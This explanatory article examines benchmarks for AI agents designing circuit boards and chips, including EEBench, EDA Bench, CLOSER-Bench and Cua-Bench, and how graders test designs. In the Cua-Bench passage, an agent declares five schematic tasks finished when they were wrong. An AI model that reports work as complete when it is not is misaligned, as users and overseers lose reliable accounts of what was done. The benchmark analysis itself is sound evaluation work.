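# Measuring whether language models can design hardware from start to finish, and giving them useful feedback

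## What does hardware design involve, and what counts as doing it end to end?

Hardware design means turning a written requirement for an electronic device into files that a factory can use to make it. Engineers mostly design printed circuit boards (PCBs) and integrated circuits, or chips. A PCB is a thin sheet that holds components and connects them with copper tracks. A chip is a piece of silicon that carries anything from a few transistors to many billions. For both, engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to draw, simulate and check a circuit before anyone makes it.

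Language models were first used in hardware design to answer questions. More recently they have worked as agents, meaning that they work over many steps, using tools and reading the results. An agent can write a circuit, run a checking program on it and try again. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 systems that use language models in EDA, including one from 2023 and 43 from the first eight months of 2026. Judging the output of these systems takes some knowledge of the steps an engineer goes through and of what software can verify at each step.

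### How a circuit board comes about

On a small board that reports room temperature, for example, a USB socket supplies 5 volts, a regulator lowers that to 3.3 volts, a sensor measures the temperature, and a microcontroller (a small computer on a single chip) reads the sensor and passes the value on.

The work starts with a requirement that specifies the board's accuracy, power supply, size and price. Nothing checks this document automatically. If the customer needs accuracy to within half a degree but the requirement allows an error of two degrees, the board can pass every later check and still be useless to them.

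Next the engineer picks parts from their datasheets, the manufacturers' documents that give each part's pins, limits and recommended wiring. Microcontrollers set a trap here, because one pin can often serve as an analog input or as a timer output, but only as one of them at a time. Qiu, Xiao and Pan (2026), in *HWE-Bench*, gave six language models the requirements and datasheets for 300 real boards and found that the models often overlooked this limit. Their grading program therefore locks a pin after its first accepted connection and reports a conflict at the second. (A separate benchmark, on repairing bugs in chip code, has the same name.)

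The engineer then creates the schematic, a drawing or code that specifies a circuit's components and connections but not their physical positions. Software reduces it to a netlist, which lists the components and which pins are connected to each other. The engineer runs an electrical rule check (ERC) on the schematic, an automatic test for wiring mistakes such as an input that nothing drives or two outputs on one wire. ERC reports a sensor supply pin that was left unwired, but it normally misses swapped clock and data lines between the sensor and microcontroller, because each wire still joins two pins of compatible types.

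SPICE simulation can catch some errors that ERC misses, because it calculates a circuit's voltages and currents numerically from models of its parts. LTspice and the open-source ngspice are two common SPICE programs. Suppose two resistors set the regulator's output and one has the wrong value, so the 3.3-volt line sits at 4.5 volts. ERC passes because the wiring is legal, but the simulation shows the wrong voltage. However, simulation can only catch errors in behavior that the part models include. A digital sensor may have no model, in which case simulation also misses the swapped lines.

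Placement sets the components' positions on the board, and routing adds the copper tracks that connect them. The resulting physical arrangement of components and wiring is called the layout. A design rule check (DRC) compares the layout with the factory's limits. For example, it flags two tracks 0.05 mm apart if the factory needs 0.15 mm. DRC mostly doesn't account for a track's purpose, so a track can be wide enough to manufacture but too thin for the current it carries. Board software can also compare the layout with the schematic, which reveals mismatches such as when an engineer changes a sensor in the schematic but forgets to update the board.

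If the sensor is placed three millimetres from the regulator, the regulator's heat can make the board report 26 degrees in a room at 22. Every check still passes, because the wiring and voltages are right, the spacing is legal and the layout matches the schematic. The designer learns of the mistake from a thermal analysis, if someone runs one, or by comparing the finished board's reading with a thermometer's. *EDA Bench*, a board-design benchmark submitted anonymously to the NeurIPS 2026 conference, explicitly excludes heat, electromagnetic compatibility and fitness for fabrication from what its score certifies. A faulty parts library can also cause errors that the checks miss. If the library numbers the sensor's pins wrongly, the schematic and layout still match because both contain the same error.

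The engineer exports the manufacturing files (copper patterns, drill positions and a parts list) from the finished layout. A factory makes the bare board and then solders on the components, a step called assembly. Someone then powers the board for the first time, measures the supply lines and loads the microcontroller's program. Some accounts define the process even more broadly. *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (2026) includes supply chains and distribution in a board's life cycle.

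### How a chip comes about

Suppose the sensor's manufacturer adds an alarm to the sensor chip itself, using a small digital circuit that compares each reading with a limit and raises a signal when the room is too hot. This flow also starts with a document, the specification. In *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design*, Xu, Li and Schlichtmann (2026) describe the usual next steps. Engineers divide the chip into modules, typically model its behaviour in a language such as C++ or MATLAB, and then write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which defines what a digital circuit computes and stores on each clock cycle. Xu and colleagues warn that a small misreading of the specification at this stage carries into later steps, and by the time engineers notice it, it looks like a low-level fault with no obvious origin.

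In verification, engineers check whether the RTL does what the specification demands. They usually use a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and compares its outputs with the expected ones. A testbench easily catches an alarm that goes off below the limit instead of above it, but it misses errors in timing, simultaneous events and rare cases that nobody thought to test. Formal proof can catch some of these errors, but it covers only the properties that somebody has written down. A program either proves that a property holds for every possible sequence of inputs or produces a sequence that breaks it. For example, it would find that the alarm's counter wraps round to zero after 65,536 readings and silently clears the alarm, which a short simulation would never reach.

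Synthesis then turns the RTL into logic elements, and place and route positions these and wires them together. After synthesis, an equivalence check, which is a kind of formal proof, confirms that the logic elements compute the same function as the RTL, but it does not catch errors in the RTL itself. Static timing analysis adds up the delays along each path through the circuit and checks that the total fits in the time available. If the clock ticks every 10 nanoseconds, a comparison that takes 12 nanoseconds fails. The engineer specifies the clock speed and the paths that matter in a constraints file, and the analysis can miss a path that is not in that file. Liu and colleagues point out that an outdated constraints file can cause timing failures even when the design file is present.

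The final product is a layout file, commonly in the GDSII format, which describes the shapes on each layer of the chip. DRC applies here as it does to boards. A layout-versus-schematic (LVS) check derives a circuit from the drawn shapes and compares it with the intended one, so it catches an alarm wire that stops one layer short of its contact. For analog circuits, and for careful digital work, engineers also repeat the simulation with parasitics, the small unwanted resistances and capacitances that the wiring adds. The file then goes to a chip factory for fabrication.

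*CLOSER-Bench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines most of this chain into one score. It multiplies the results of seven checks: functional simulation, equivalence, simulation of the synthesised logic, timing, routing, DRC and LVS. Each result is one for a pass and zero for a failure, so a single failure makes the whole score zero. This rule is strict, but it has the same limits as the individual checks. For example, a design can still score one if the specification gives the alarm limit as 80 degrees Celsius when the customer meant Fahrenheit.

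### How researchers score an agent

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. The model works on the tasks through a harness, the software that gives it tools, files, instructions and limits. In *EDA Bench*, for instance, GPT-5.5 works in a harness named Codex CLI and can use the board-design program KiCad. A grader is the program that decides whether, or to what extent, a submitted design is correct. Some papers call the grader an oracle, but that term overstates how reliable it is.

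The pass rate is the share of designs that the grader accepts, and its meaning depends on what counts as a pass. In March 2026, Qiu and colleagues reported results for models that are now several generations old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 77.73% of the connection rules and 67.92% of the simulation tests, but only 8.15% of its designs were right as a whole. If a design had to pass ten independent checks, each with a 78% chance, it would pass all ten about 8% of the time. Real checks are not independent, but the arithmetic shows why a model can pass most checks and still produce few working boards.

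The loosest measure is whether the files open. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI, at medium reasoning, produced KiCad projects that the grader could read for all 35 tasks in *EDA Bench*, but it scored 2.79% for electrical behaviour.

Researchers often let a model try several times and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 10%, for example, pass@10 is about 65%. In practice, researchers estimate pass@k by running n attempts, counting the c that pass, and computing 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all sets of k attempts that contain no success.

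A pass@10 of 65% is useful only if someone can find the good attempt among the ten with little effort. This is often easy for programs, because a set of tests can check all ten in minutes, but it is harder for hardware.

### What a test costs

A programmer can easily check whether a function works by running it on the kind of machine where it will be used. A hardware engineer spends most of a project testing substitutes for the finished hardware, and even these tests can be slow. Zhou and colleagues say that a simulation takes seconds, synthesis and timing analysis take minutes, and one attempt at place and route takes tens of minutes. On a machine with 96 processor cores, they took a small processor of 27,590 logic cells from RTL to layout in 18.3 minutes. Their proposed rules therefore limit how often an agent may run place and route, with three runs allowed on the lowest budget. They also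 object to pass@k as a measure of such work, because a design improves gradually and the feedback comes late. When timing fails after routing, the cause may lie in the RTL, the constraints or the placement, and the report may not show which.

The real test of a design comes after these checks, when it is built. A prototype board commonly takes a week or more to make, assemble and ship. A chip takes months and costs from thousands of dollars for a share of a wafer on an old process to many millions on a new one. Engineers regularly rescue a faulty prototype board by cutting a track and soldering on a wire, and a second version is normal. Qiu and colleagues therefore overstate a little when they call board design a system with zero fault tolerance, on the grounds that one misconnected power pin can destroy the assembly. Chips allow far less repair and revision. Nobody can manufacture a thousand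 trial boards or chips to score a model, so almost every benchmark stops at design files and relies on the checks described above.

### Where "end to end" starts and stops

Benchmarks differ a great deal in which files they start from and which they stop at. In the strict sense, end to end means from a written requirement to files that could go to a factory, but many authors use the phrase for a smaller part of that process. Qiu and colleagues describe their benchmark as a test of end-to-end design proficiency, but it stops at a netlist, before any components are placed or copper is drawn. *LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes a workflow that runs from high-level requirements to a design tested with a top-level testbench, which leaves out physical layout.

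Companies' announcements differ just as widely in how much of the design process they cover. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it showed the model turning a schematic into what it called a "manufacturable PCB". The run took 2 minutes and 54 seconds, according to *Can LLMs Design PCBs?* (2026), a blog post by Quilter, which itself automates board layout. Posch (2026), discussing the benchmark EEBench in *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?*, observed that getting from a schematic to a routed board is one step of many. In OpenAI's demonstration, the requirement, the parts and the circuit were already settled. Two months later, Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) covered much more of the process. It reported a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet that worked as built, without any fixes to their circuitry.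 The model was Claude Fable 5.2 and Diode Computers built the devices, according to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026). This was a demonstration of three devices, reported by the model's own developer, and it gives no pass rate.

Chip benchmarks have traditionally covered only a short part of the design process. The older ones begin at a specification and mostly stop at simulation or synthesis. Others cover only later stages. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) has 353 tasks on physical design, and *ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts agents from a finished netlist of transistors. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) begins later still, with the rule violations and missed performance targets that remain after the tools have run. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) addresses the whole process from specification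 to layout, while *AIChipBench* (2026) focuses on the design of AI accelerators. Some benchmarks with similar names involve no design work in the ordinary sense. *PCB-Bench*, for example, consists largely of questions about circuit boards, about 3,700 of them in text alone.

The same three entries describe any of these works, and a reader can fill them in for a new one.

| Work | Start point | Stop point | Final check |
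|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Requirements and datasheets | Board netlist | Connection rules, SPICE simulation |
| *EDA Bench* | Prompt for a board that already exists as open hardware | Routed KiCad project | ERC, DRC, simulation of the routed board |
| OpenAI's demonstration, as described by Posch | Finished schematic | Routed board | None reported |
| Anthropic | Request for a device | Built prototype | Whether the device worked |
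| *LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow* | High-level requirements | Digital design before layout | Top-level testbench |
| Li and colleagues | Transistor netlist | GDSII layout | Physical verification, simulation with parasitics |
| Wong | Specification | Chip layout | Functional tests, physical checks, timing and power analysis or simulation with parasitics |

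Zhou and colleagues derive three tasks from one specification. The first ends at RTL, the second starts with RTL that works but is physically weak and ends at the layout, and the third covers both stages. An agent might succeed at each of the first two tasks but fail the third, for example by repeatedly tuning the placement when the fault lies in the RTL. Comparing results across the three tasks would show this directly, but in July 2026 the comparison was still only planned.

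There is already evidence, on a smaller scale, that the starting point matters. Snorkel AI's *Cua-Bench* tested an agent on 25 tasks in KiCad's schematic editor. The agent completed four, each of which involved changing a single component in an existing schematic. It completed none of the 16 tasks that began with an empty sheet.

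## How is an engineering requirement turned into a test?

A customer may ask for a meter that keeps its reading when someone unplugs it. A program can't grade a circuit against that request until someone chooses a quantity to measure, the conditions for measuring it and a limit. For example, a simulator might then check that the processor's supply stays above 3.3 volts for at least 20 milliseconds after the power fails, while the processor draws 50 milliamps.

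EEBench, an electrical-engineering benchmark for agents, consists of tasks like this one. It was developed by atopile, whose product lets people and AI agents describe circuits as code and turn them into KiCad boards. Quilter reports that the first version has 13 tasks in analog and digital circuit design and grades the answers by simulation. The agent starts from a requirement, designs a circuit and chooses the parts, but does not lay out the board. atopile acknowledges that the scores do not yet show whether a model can lay out a complete product, get it manufactured and make it run.

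The agent writes its circuit as text that names the parts and connects their pins, and several of atopile's existing tools then check it. A constraint solver looks for conflicts between ranges of values, such as a supply of 5 volts plus or minus 5%. It would reject a capacitor rated for 4 volts on that supply without running a simulation. The developers list operating temperatures, voltage ranges and stacked tolerances (small errors in several parts that add up) as typical uses. Simulation uses ready-made models of parts such as resistors and capacitors, and electrical rule checking (ERC) covers the wiring. The developers also list design rule checking (DRC), but it checks layouts, so it can be of little use in a benchmark without them.

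EEBench's developers say they could build it with reasonable effort only because these tools already existed. They found it hard to define a good electrical design in a way that a program can apply, since most engineers rely on intuition and long experience. They describe the benchmark as an attempt to formalise that judgment. Before EEBench, *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) also used simulation instead of fixed answers to judge design tasks, in electronics and other branches of engineering.

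### Twenty milliseconds without power

In one EEBench task, a circuit must keep its processor running for 20 milliseconds after its 5-volt supply disappears, so that the processor can save an accumulated reading. Engineers call this hold-up. Massenet (2014), of the power-supply maker GAIA Converter, defines it as the minimum time equipment must keep operating without input power. His examples for military and aviation standards range from 50 milliseconds to one second.

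How long a processor needs to save data when power fails depends on what it has to save and where. In an example from Analog Devices' *How to Save Data During a Power Fail Without Corrupting It*, the supply falls from 4.75 to 4.0 volts in 300 microseconds. The processor runs at 25 MHz and takes about six clock cycles per instruction, so it can execute about 1,250 instructions in that time. That is plenty to copy a few numbers, but writing them to permanent memory often takes several milliseconds.

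Most models quickly arrive at the right basic idea, the developers say, which is to add a capacitor. A capacitor stores charge while the supply is on and releases it when the supply fails. The harder part is choosing its size. If a capacitor with capacitance C delivers a steady current I for a time t, its voltage falls by ΔV = I t / C. The smallest capacitor that will do is therefore

C = I t / ΔV.

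Suppose the processor draws 50 milliamps and works until its supply falls from 5 volts to 3.3, a drop of 1.7 volts. The current and voltages are illustrative and do not come from EEBench. Then C = 0.05 × 0.020 / 1.7 ≈ 0.000588 farads, or 588 microfarads (µF).

A designer who orders exactly 588 µF will probably get less. A capacitor with a 20% manufacturing tolerance may have only 470 µF. Ceramic capacitors also lose capacitance when there is a voltage across them. If the voltage reduces the remaining capacitance by 40%, 282 µF is left, and the processor stops after 9.6 milliseconds, less than half the required time. To have 588 µF left after both losses, the designer needs 588 / (0.8 × 0.6), or about 1,225 µF.

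Datasheets for ceramic capacitors usually show how much capacitance they lose when voltage is applied, so an agent can look it up. Hackaday (2026) describes an experimenter, Tahmid, who had miscalculated the voltage ripple in a circuit. He recalculated it using the capacitors' reduced capacitance at 10 volts and got much closer, but was still 14.5% off the true value. A design with no margin beyond 1,225 µF would still fail with an error that large.

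The simple formula also leaves out the diode an engineer would normally add so that current flows only towards the processor. Without it, a capacitor connected straight to the 5-volt line would feed everything else on that line too. A common type of diode lowers the voltage by about 0.3 volts, so the capacitor starts at 4.7 volts, only 1.4 volts above the limit, and the requirement rises from 588 to 714 µF before any allowance for losses. If the supply may also run 5% low, at 4.75 volts, the permitted drop shrinks to 1.15 volts and the requirement rises to 870 µF. After allowing for the same two losses as before, the designer has to buy about 1,810 µF.

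The current may not be steady either. Some voltage regulators draw more current as their input voltage falls, to keep the power constant. An engineer then calculates the capacitance from the stored energy, using C = 2 P t / (V₁² − V₂²), where P is the power and V₁ and V₂ are the starting and final voltages. For a constant 0.25 watts, which is 50 milliamps at 5 volts, this gives 709 µF instead of 588 µF.

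The capacitor calculation above is too cautious because the 40% loss applies at 5 volts, and a ceramic capacitor regains some of its capacitance as its voltage falls. A simulation would account for this if its model of the capacitor varied capacitance with voltage instead of fixing it at 282 µF.

### Nominal values or worst cases?

A grader that simulates the circuit with nominal values, the ones printed on the parts, would pass the 588 µF design, while a grader that assumes the worst values would fail it. EEBench favours the stricter view, noting that a design can work with nominal values and then fail with the parts that arrive.

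Worst cases take more work to test. A grader can simulate the circuit at every combination of extremes, for example with the lowest capacitance, the highest current and the lowest supply voltage. Five uncertain quantities with two extremes each give 32 combinations, which are easy to simulate, but ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. This method also misses any fault that occurs only between the extremes.

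A constraint solver can handle whole ranges at once. If the capacitance is between 600 and 900 µF, the current is between 45 and 55 milliamps and the permitted drop is 1.7 volts, the hold-up time is between 18.5 and 34 milliseconds, so the design fails a 20-millisecond requirement. The solver can show this without a simulation, but only if someone has written an equation for the quantity being tested. For a circuit with complicated behaviour, such as an amplifier that may start to oscillate, simulation is often the only practical choice.

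Worst-case tests can also be too strict. Thirteen capacitors will rarely all be 20% low at once if their errors are independent, but they may well all be low together if they come from the same production batch. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how the parts were bought, which the circuit doesn't show. An engineer might insist on the full worst case for a medical device, but might reasonably accept a few units in a thousand losing their reading in a cheap toy.

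### Why not simply use an enormous capacitor?

If hold-up time were the only test, an agent could pass by choosing the largest capacitor in the catalogue. A grader can also measure the drawbacks that EEBench lists for extra capacitance: it costs more, takes up space and makes the supply line slower to recover when the power returns.

Suppose a protective circuit limits the current into the capacitor to 100 milliamps, and the customer wants an empty capacitor to reach 5 volts within 100 milliseconds. Recharging takes C × 5 / 0.1 seconds, where C is the capacitance in farads. The worst case for recharging is a capacitance 20% above the labeled value, but for hold-up it is 20% below, so a grader has to test both ends of the range.

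The table below applies these checks to four possible designs for the simple circuit without a diode. The prices are made up. Two of the designs use an electrolytic capacitor, a cheaper and usually taller type that loses almost no capacitance under voltage.

| Design | Nominal capacitance | Hold-up, nominal | Hold-up, worst case | Recharge, worst case | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 ceramic capacitors | 600 µF | 20.4 ms | 9.8 ms | 36 ms | $1.80 |
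| 13 ceramic capacitors | 1,300 µF | 44.2 ms | 21.2 ms | 78 ms | $3.90 |
| 1 electrolytic capacitor | 1,000 µF | 34.0 ms | 27.2 ms | 60 ms | $0.20 |
| 1 large electrolytic capacitor | 4,700 µF | 159.8 ms | 127.8 ms | 282 ms | $0.60 |

The six ceramic capacitors pass with nominal values but fail in the worst case. The large electrolytic capacitor easily meets the hold-up requirement but takes almost three times the allowed time to recharge. The other two designs, the single electrolytic capacitor and the thirteen ceramic ones, pass both tests, and the electrolytic design costs about a twentieth as much.

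Electrolytic capacitors have drawbacks, though. One that is 10 mm across covers only 79 square millimetres, compared with 104 for thirteen ceramic capacitors of 3.2 by 2.5 mm, not counting the gaps between them. But it may stand more than a centimetre tall, which is too tall for a slim case, while the ceramic capacitors lie nearly flat. Electrolytic capacitors also dry out over the years and lose capacitance in the cold. A grader that tests only new parts at room temperature would not detect either problem.

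### How do the checks become a score?

The chip benchmark CLOSER-Bench multiplies seven pass-or-fail results, so a design that fails any check scores zero. EEBench gives partial credit. Technical performance makes up 65% of its score, and cost efficiency, measured against a reference list of parts, makes up the other 35%.

Suppose a design that passes every technical test earns all 65 points, and its cost points are 35 times the reference price divided by its own price. If the design with the single electrolytic capacitor is the reference, it scores 100%. The thirteen ceramic capacitors also work, but they score only 66.8%. That penalty may suit a manufacturer of a million meters, for whom the price difference comes to $3.7 million, but someone building one prototype would hardly care about the difference.

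With weights like these, the grader also has to withhold cost points from circuits that don't work. Otherwise the cheapest design, which has no capacitor, would get all 35.

Partial credit helps in comparing models that rarely produce a perfect design. A circuit that holds up for 19 milliseconds is closer to success than one that lasts for two, but a pass-or-fail test scores them the same. Both circuits may still lose the customer's reading, so it would be useful to publish both the graded score and the share of designs that meet every requirement.

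An EEBench score combines technical marks with cost, so it is not a pass rate. In early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked first with 69.3%, plus or minus 10 points. If the score is a plain weighted average, Astra could have reached it either by earning full technical marks with expensive designs or by earning about 53% of the technical marks with designs as cheap as the reference.

Quilter describes Astra's result as roughly in line with Claude Opus 5's. Gemini 3.8 Flash was fifth at the time with 55.4%. Older OpenAI models did considerably worse, with GPT-5.5 scoring 42.3% (plus or minus 10.1) and GPT-5.6 Sol 39.4% (plus or minus 8.7). All these models designed their circuits through atopile.

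The developers run each model several times on each task and average the results. They were surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than its predecessor, but said the result matched their experience using the model in atopile. The gap is smaller than either model's stated uncertainty, so it may be due to chance.

Average scores also don't show how reliable a model is. In September, one user looking at the distribution of scores noticed that Claude Opus 5 rarely fell below 50%, while Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes excelled and sometimes failed completely. An engineer who checks every design carefully might prefer Fable 5.1, while one who wants a usable first draft every time would prefer Opus 5.

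### How much should the agent be told?

When engineers discussed EEBench online in September, one objected that if the agent is supposed to allow for tolerances and voltage loss without being told, the test mostly measures whether a model guesses the requirements that the benchmark's makers had in mind.

A test can fairly check some, but not all, requirements that the customer didn't state. For example, ceramic capacitors lose capacitance under voltage. A competent engineer knows this or finds it in the datasheet, so the customer shouldn't have to mention it. Finding such requirements is a large part of the design work. When Anthropic began to train Claude on electronics with Diode Computers, a little over a year before November 2026, one of the simple tasks was to read a chip's datasheet and work out which other parts the chip needs to run.

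The 100-millisecond limit on recharging is different because the customer chooses it. No datasheet contains it, and another customer might accept a full second. If a grader fails the large electrolytic capacitor for exceeding an unstated limit, passing depends on guessing that limit by luck.

Some requirements depend on facts the agent must be told. If the meter gets its 5 volts from a USB socket, the USB standard allows at most 10 µF of capacitance directly across the supply when the device is plugged in, because a larger capacitor would draw too large a surge of current. Every design in the table breaks that rule unless the current limiter is in front of the capacitor. An agent should know the rule, but it can apply it only if it has been told that the power comes from USB.

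Stating everything, however, can make the task too easy. If the prompt includes the assumption that 48% of the nominal capacitance remains, the agent only has to do a division, which models have been able to do for years. A sensible compromise is to state every limit that depends on the customer's wishes and leave the physics to the agent. A benchmark could also let the agent ask questions, as an engineer would, and answer them from a fixed list so that every model gets the same information.

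The developers partly answer the objection when they talk about formalising engineers' intuition. Experienced engineers add margin without being asked, and a benchmark that never tested for it would miss something important. But this defends EEBench only where experienced engineers would agree on the margin. One way to check is to give several of them the same prompts and see whether their designs pass.

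### Code or a drawing program?

An agent can describe a circuit in text, or it can draw one in a program such as KiCad's schematic editor by looking at screenshots, moving the pointer and clicking. EEBench uses text. Its developers say this has worked much better for them than asking a model to draw lines on a screen, and that it makes the benchmark more a test of electronics and less a test of computer use.

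Cua-Bench, which Snorkel AI published in June 2026, shows how much the drawing program can hinder an agent. A frontier computer-use agent passed only four (16%) of the benchmark's 25 expert-written schematic tasks.

In 16 of the failed tasks, the agent reached the maximum number of steps without reporting that it had finished. In the other five, it declared the work done when the schematic was wrong. Snorkel AI classified the errors, and about 80% of the mentions concerned planning, perception or inefficient navigation. An agent that makes such errors may still know which capacitor it needs. Because so many runs hit the step limit, a higher limit might have raised the score, though probably not for the five designs that the agent wrongly considered finished.

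Results from June are already old. In OpenAI's September demonstration, GPT-6 Astra worked through KiCad's graphical interface. Quilter, which is otherwise critical of the demonstration, calls it the strongest computer-use result any lab has shown on electronics. The demonstration was a single video, so it gives no success rate to compare with Cua-Bench's 16%, and it showed layout, not schematic drawing. Still, it makes it unlikely that a current model would operate the program as badly.

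Text will still have advantages over graphical tools when agents get better at pointing and clicking. A program can compare two versions of a text file line by line, run the checks after every change and report an error at a particular line. The text can also include the permitted range for each value, which engineers working from a drawing usually keep in their heads or in a note. But many companies keep their designs in graphical tools and expect a readable schematic for review, so if an agent can only write code, somebody else has to draw the schematic.

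None of this requires atopile. SKiDL and tscircuit also describe circuits as code, and an agent can edit KiCad's plain-text files without using the graphical interface.

That matters because atopile has a commercial interest in the answer. Some engineers dismissed EEBench as a disguised advertisement. Quilter raises a similar concern, noting that atopile builds and funds the benchmark, and that its conclusion that models know more electronics than they can show through a graphical interface fits the product it offers. Quilter also has a commercial interest, since it competes for the same customers with automatic layout software, and it admits that its own evidence is self-published. Even so, it finds atopile's conclusion credible for requirements and schematics, the stage that EEBench covers.

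The developers reply that they spent a lot of time finding out which model works best in their own agent, and thought the results were interesting enough to share. They also disclose their role. This is a fairly good answer for the ranking of models, because a company choosing a model for its own product has good reason to rank them correctly, and atopile gains little if Google's model beats OpenAI's.

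EEBench provides weaker evidence on whether models should design circuits in code or by drawing them. It gives every model the same code-based tools, so its scores don't compare code with a graphical interface. Comparing its scores with Cua-Bench's wouldn't isolate the effect of the interface either, because the tasks, models, dates and graders all differ. Testing atopile's claim would require giving one model the same 13 tasks twice, once with atopile and once with KiCad's schematic editor, and grading both sets of circuits with the same simulations.

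## How can a program grade a circuit that has many right answers?

An engineer who needs a 3.3-volt sensor to exchange data with a 5-volt microcontroller can connect them through a level-shifting chip or with two transistors and four resistors. Both circuits work, but they share almost no parts, so a program that compares each one with a single reference drawing will mark at least one wrong.

Comparison with a reference can also give a broken circuit a high score. A netlist that matches 199 of the reference's 200 connections is 99.5% similar to it, but the board won't work if the remaining connection ties a supply pin to ground. For this reason, Qiu and colleagues consider text-similarity scores practically meaningless for hardware.

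Chip designers can often avoid this problem with an equivalence check, but no such general proof exists for boards. Boards mix power, analog and digital parts, and manufacturers rarely publish their chips' internal designs. Graders for boards therefore test narrower properties than overall correctness, such as how the circuit behaves at its connectors or whether its wiring follows the datasheets.

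### Measuring a board from the outside

In *EDA Bench*, an agent has to reconstruct 35 open-hardware boards in KiCad. The score depends on how each board behaves at its external connectors, not on its component names, parts list, outline or track shapes. Each task has a contract, a file that lists the board's external ports, the signals to apply, the points to measure, the expected results and the tolerances. The agent's workspace contains neither the contract nor the reference board.

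One of the tasks is an RS-485 board, which turns a microcontroller's serial signal into a pair of opposite voltages for a long cable. The grader first finds and parses the KiCad project, and a missing or malformed project scores zero. It then runs KiCad's electrical rules check (ERC) and design rules check (DRC) and extracts the connectors, pads, nets and routed copper. It extracts the copper because a track can stop a millimetre short of its pad, so that the signal never arrives even though the netlist looks correct.

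Next, the grader matches the submitted connectors to the ports in the contract. For example, it must determine which pin carries the first wire of the cable. The matching does not depend on the connector's name, so the agent may call it J1 or J7.

The grader then applies the contract's signals in ngspice and samples the voltages at the ports. The simulation includes the tracks' parasitics and any short circuits. It uses generic behavioural models of the chips rather than the manufacturers' models. A generic model can show that a signal gets across the board, but a bare wire could also carry the signal, so the grader checks that the board contains the active parts the task needs and that they have power.

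These measurements produce sub-scores for port mapping, continuity of the copper, simulated behaviour and the presence of the required circuitry. The contract combines them into a functional score, f. Severe faults then impose caps, which are upper limits on the final score, s:

s = min(f, c₁, c₂, …)

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the caps for the faults that the grader found. In an invented example, an RS-485 board scores 1.0 for port mapping, 0.9 for continuity, 0.8 for simulation and 0.7 for circuitry. With equal weights, f is 0.85. But if the supply track also touches a ground track, which shorts the power supply, and the cap for that fault is 0.15, the board scores 0.15 instead of 0.85.

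Caps are less strict than CLOSER-Bench's all-or-nothing rule, but they can still hide progress. A much worse board with an f of 0.3 and the same short would also score 0.15, so an agent's score would not rise if it improved everything except the short.

The benchmark's main result is a mean weighted by difficulty:

S = Σ w(dᵢ) sᵢ / Σ w(dᵢ)

In this formula, sᵢ is the score for board i, and w(dᵢ) is the weight for its difficulty. The weight is 1 for each of the two very easy boards, 1.5 for the five easy, 2 for the four medium, 3 for the twelve hard, 4 for the seven very hard and 5 for the five extreme, so the weights add up to 106.5. If the RS-485 board counts as medium, the short reduces its contribution to the total from 1.6 percentage points to 0.28. An agent that perfectly rebuilt the seven easiest boards and nothing else would score 8.9%.

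### Breaking boards on purpose

A low score can mean a bad design or a bad grader. Programmers have a similar problem with their tests, and one way to address it is to insert errors into a working program and check whether the tests fail. *EDA Bench* did this with circuit boards.

The developers began with the 35 reference boards, all of which scored 1.0. They then sabotaged each board by removing its active circuitry or, if it had none, its external connections. None of the sabotaged boards scored above 0.15, although the test required only a score below 0.75. Another 162 boards, drawn from a larger set of 40 candidate tasks, were altered to have more specific faults, such as an unrouted net, an isolated pad, a signal tied to ground or a missing board outline. All 162 passed the validation.

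The developers also tested harmless changes, because a grader that rejected everything would catch every fault. A USB-C board with renamed connectors still scored 1.0, and one with track widths changed to other plausible values scored at least 0.85. When they made the tracks too thin to manufacture reliably, the score fell to 0.35 or less.

This is more testing than most graders get, but neither test shows whether the grader accepts a correct board whose circuit differs from the reference, which is the case a behavioural grader is meant to handle. The reference boards aren't a random sample of correct boards, because the developers built the tasks around them. If they were, all 35 passing would make it fairly safe to conclude that the grader rejects fewer than about 8% of correct boards. The harmless changes that the developers report were all to a USB-C board, and they didn't alter its circuit.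 The most useful addition would be a second set of boards, designed by engineers who had seen only the prompts.

The faults are also fairly crude. Removing every chip is easy to detect. A resistor with ten times the right value is a more typical mistake and a better test. The developers had written two more kinds of fault (swapped connector pins and active parts without power) but had not yet run them across the whole benchmark.

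### Thirty-five projects that open

In May 2026 the developers graded six combinations of model and harness, all with web access. Codex CLI ran GPT-5.5 at four levels of reasoning, and a harness named Pi ran the other two models.

| Model and harness | Weighted score | Readable projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, low reasoning, Codex CLI | 1.24% | 31 of 35 |
| GPT-5.5, medium, Codex CLI | 2.79% | 35 of 35 |
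| GPT-5.5, high, Codex CLI | 2.93% | 11 of 35 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high, Codex CLI | 4.58% | 21 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high, Pi | 1.13% | 1 of 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high, Pi | 0% | 0 of 35 |

GPT-5.5 produced fewer readable projects at extra-high reasoning than at medium, but it scored better. The estimated cost was $183 at extra-high and $84 at medium. The developers ran each combination through the tasks only once and do not claim that the differences are statistically significant.

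The faults were mostly basic. The agents placed connectors with plausible labels, then left their pads unconnected, split one net across separate pieces of copper, or attached a pin to the wrong signal. Some boards lacked the chip that was supposed to perform their main function.

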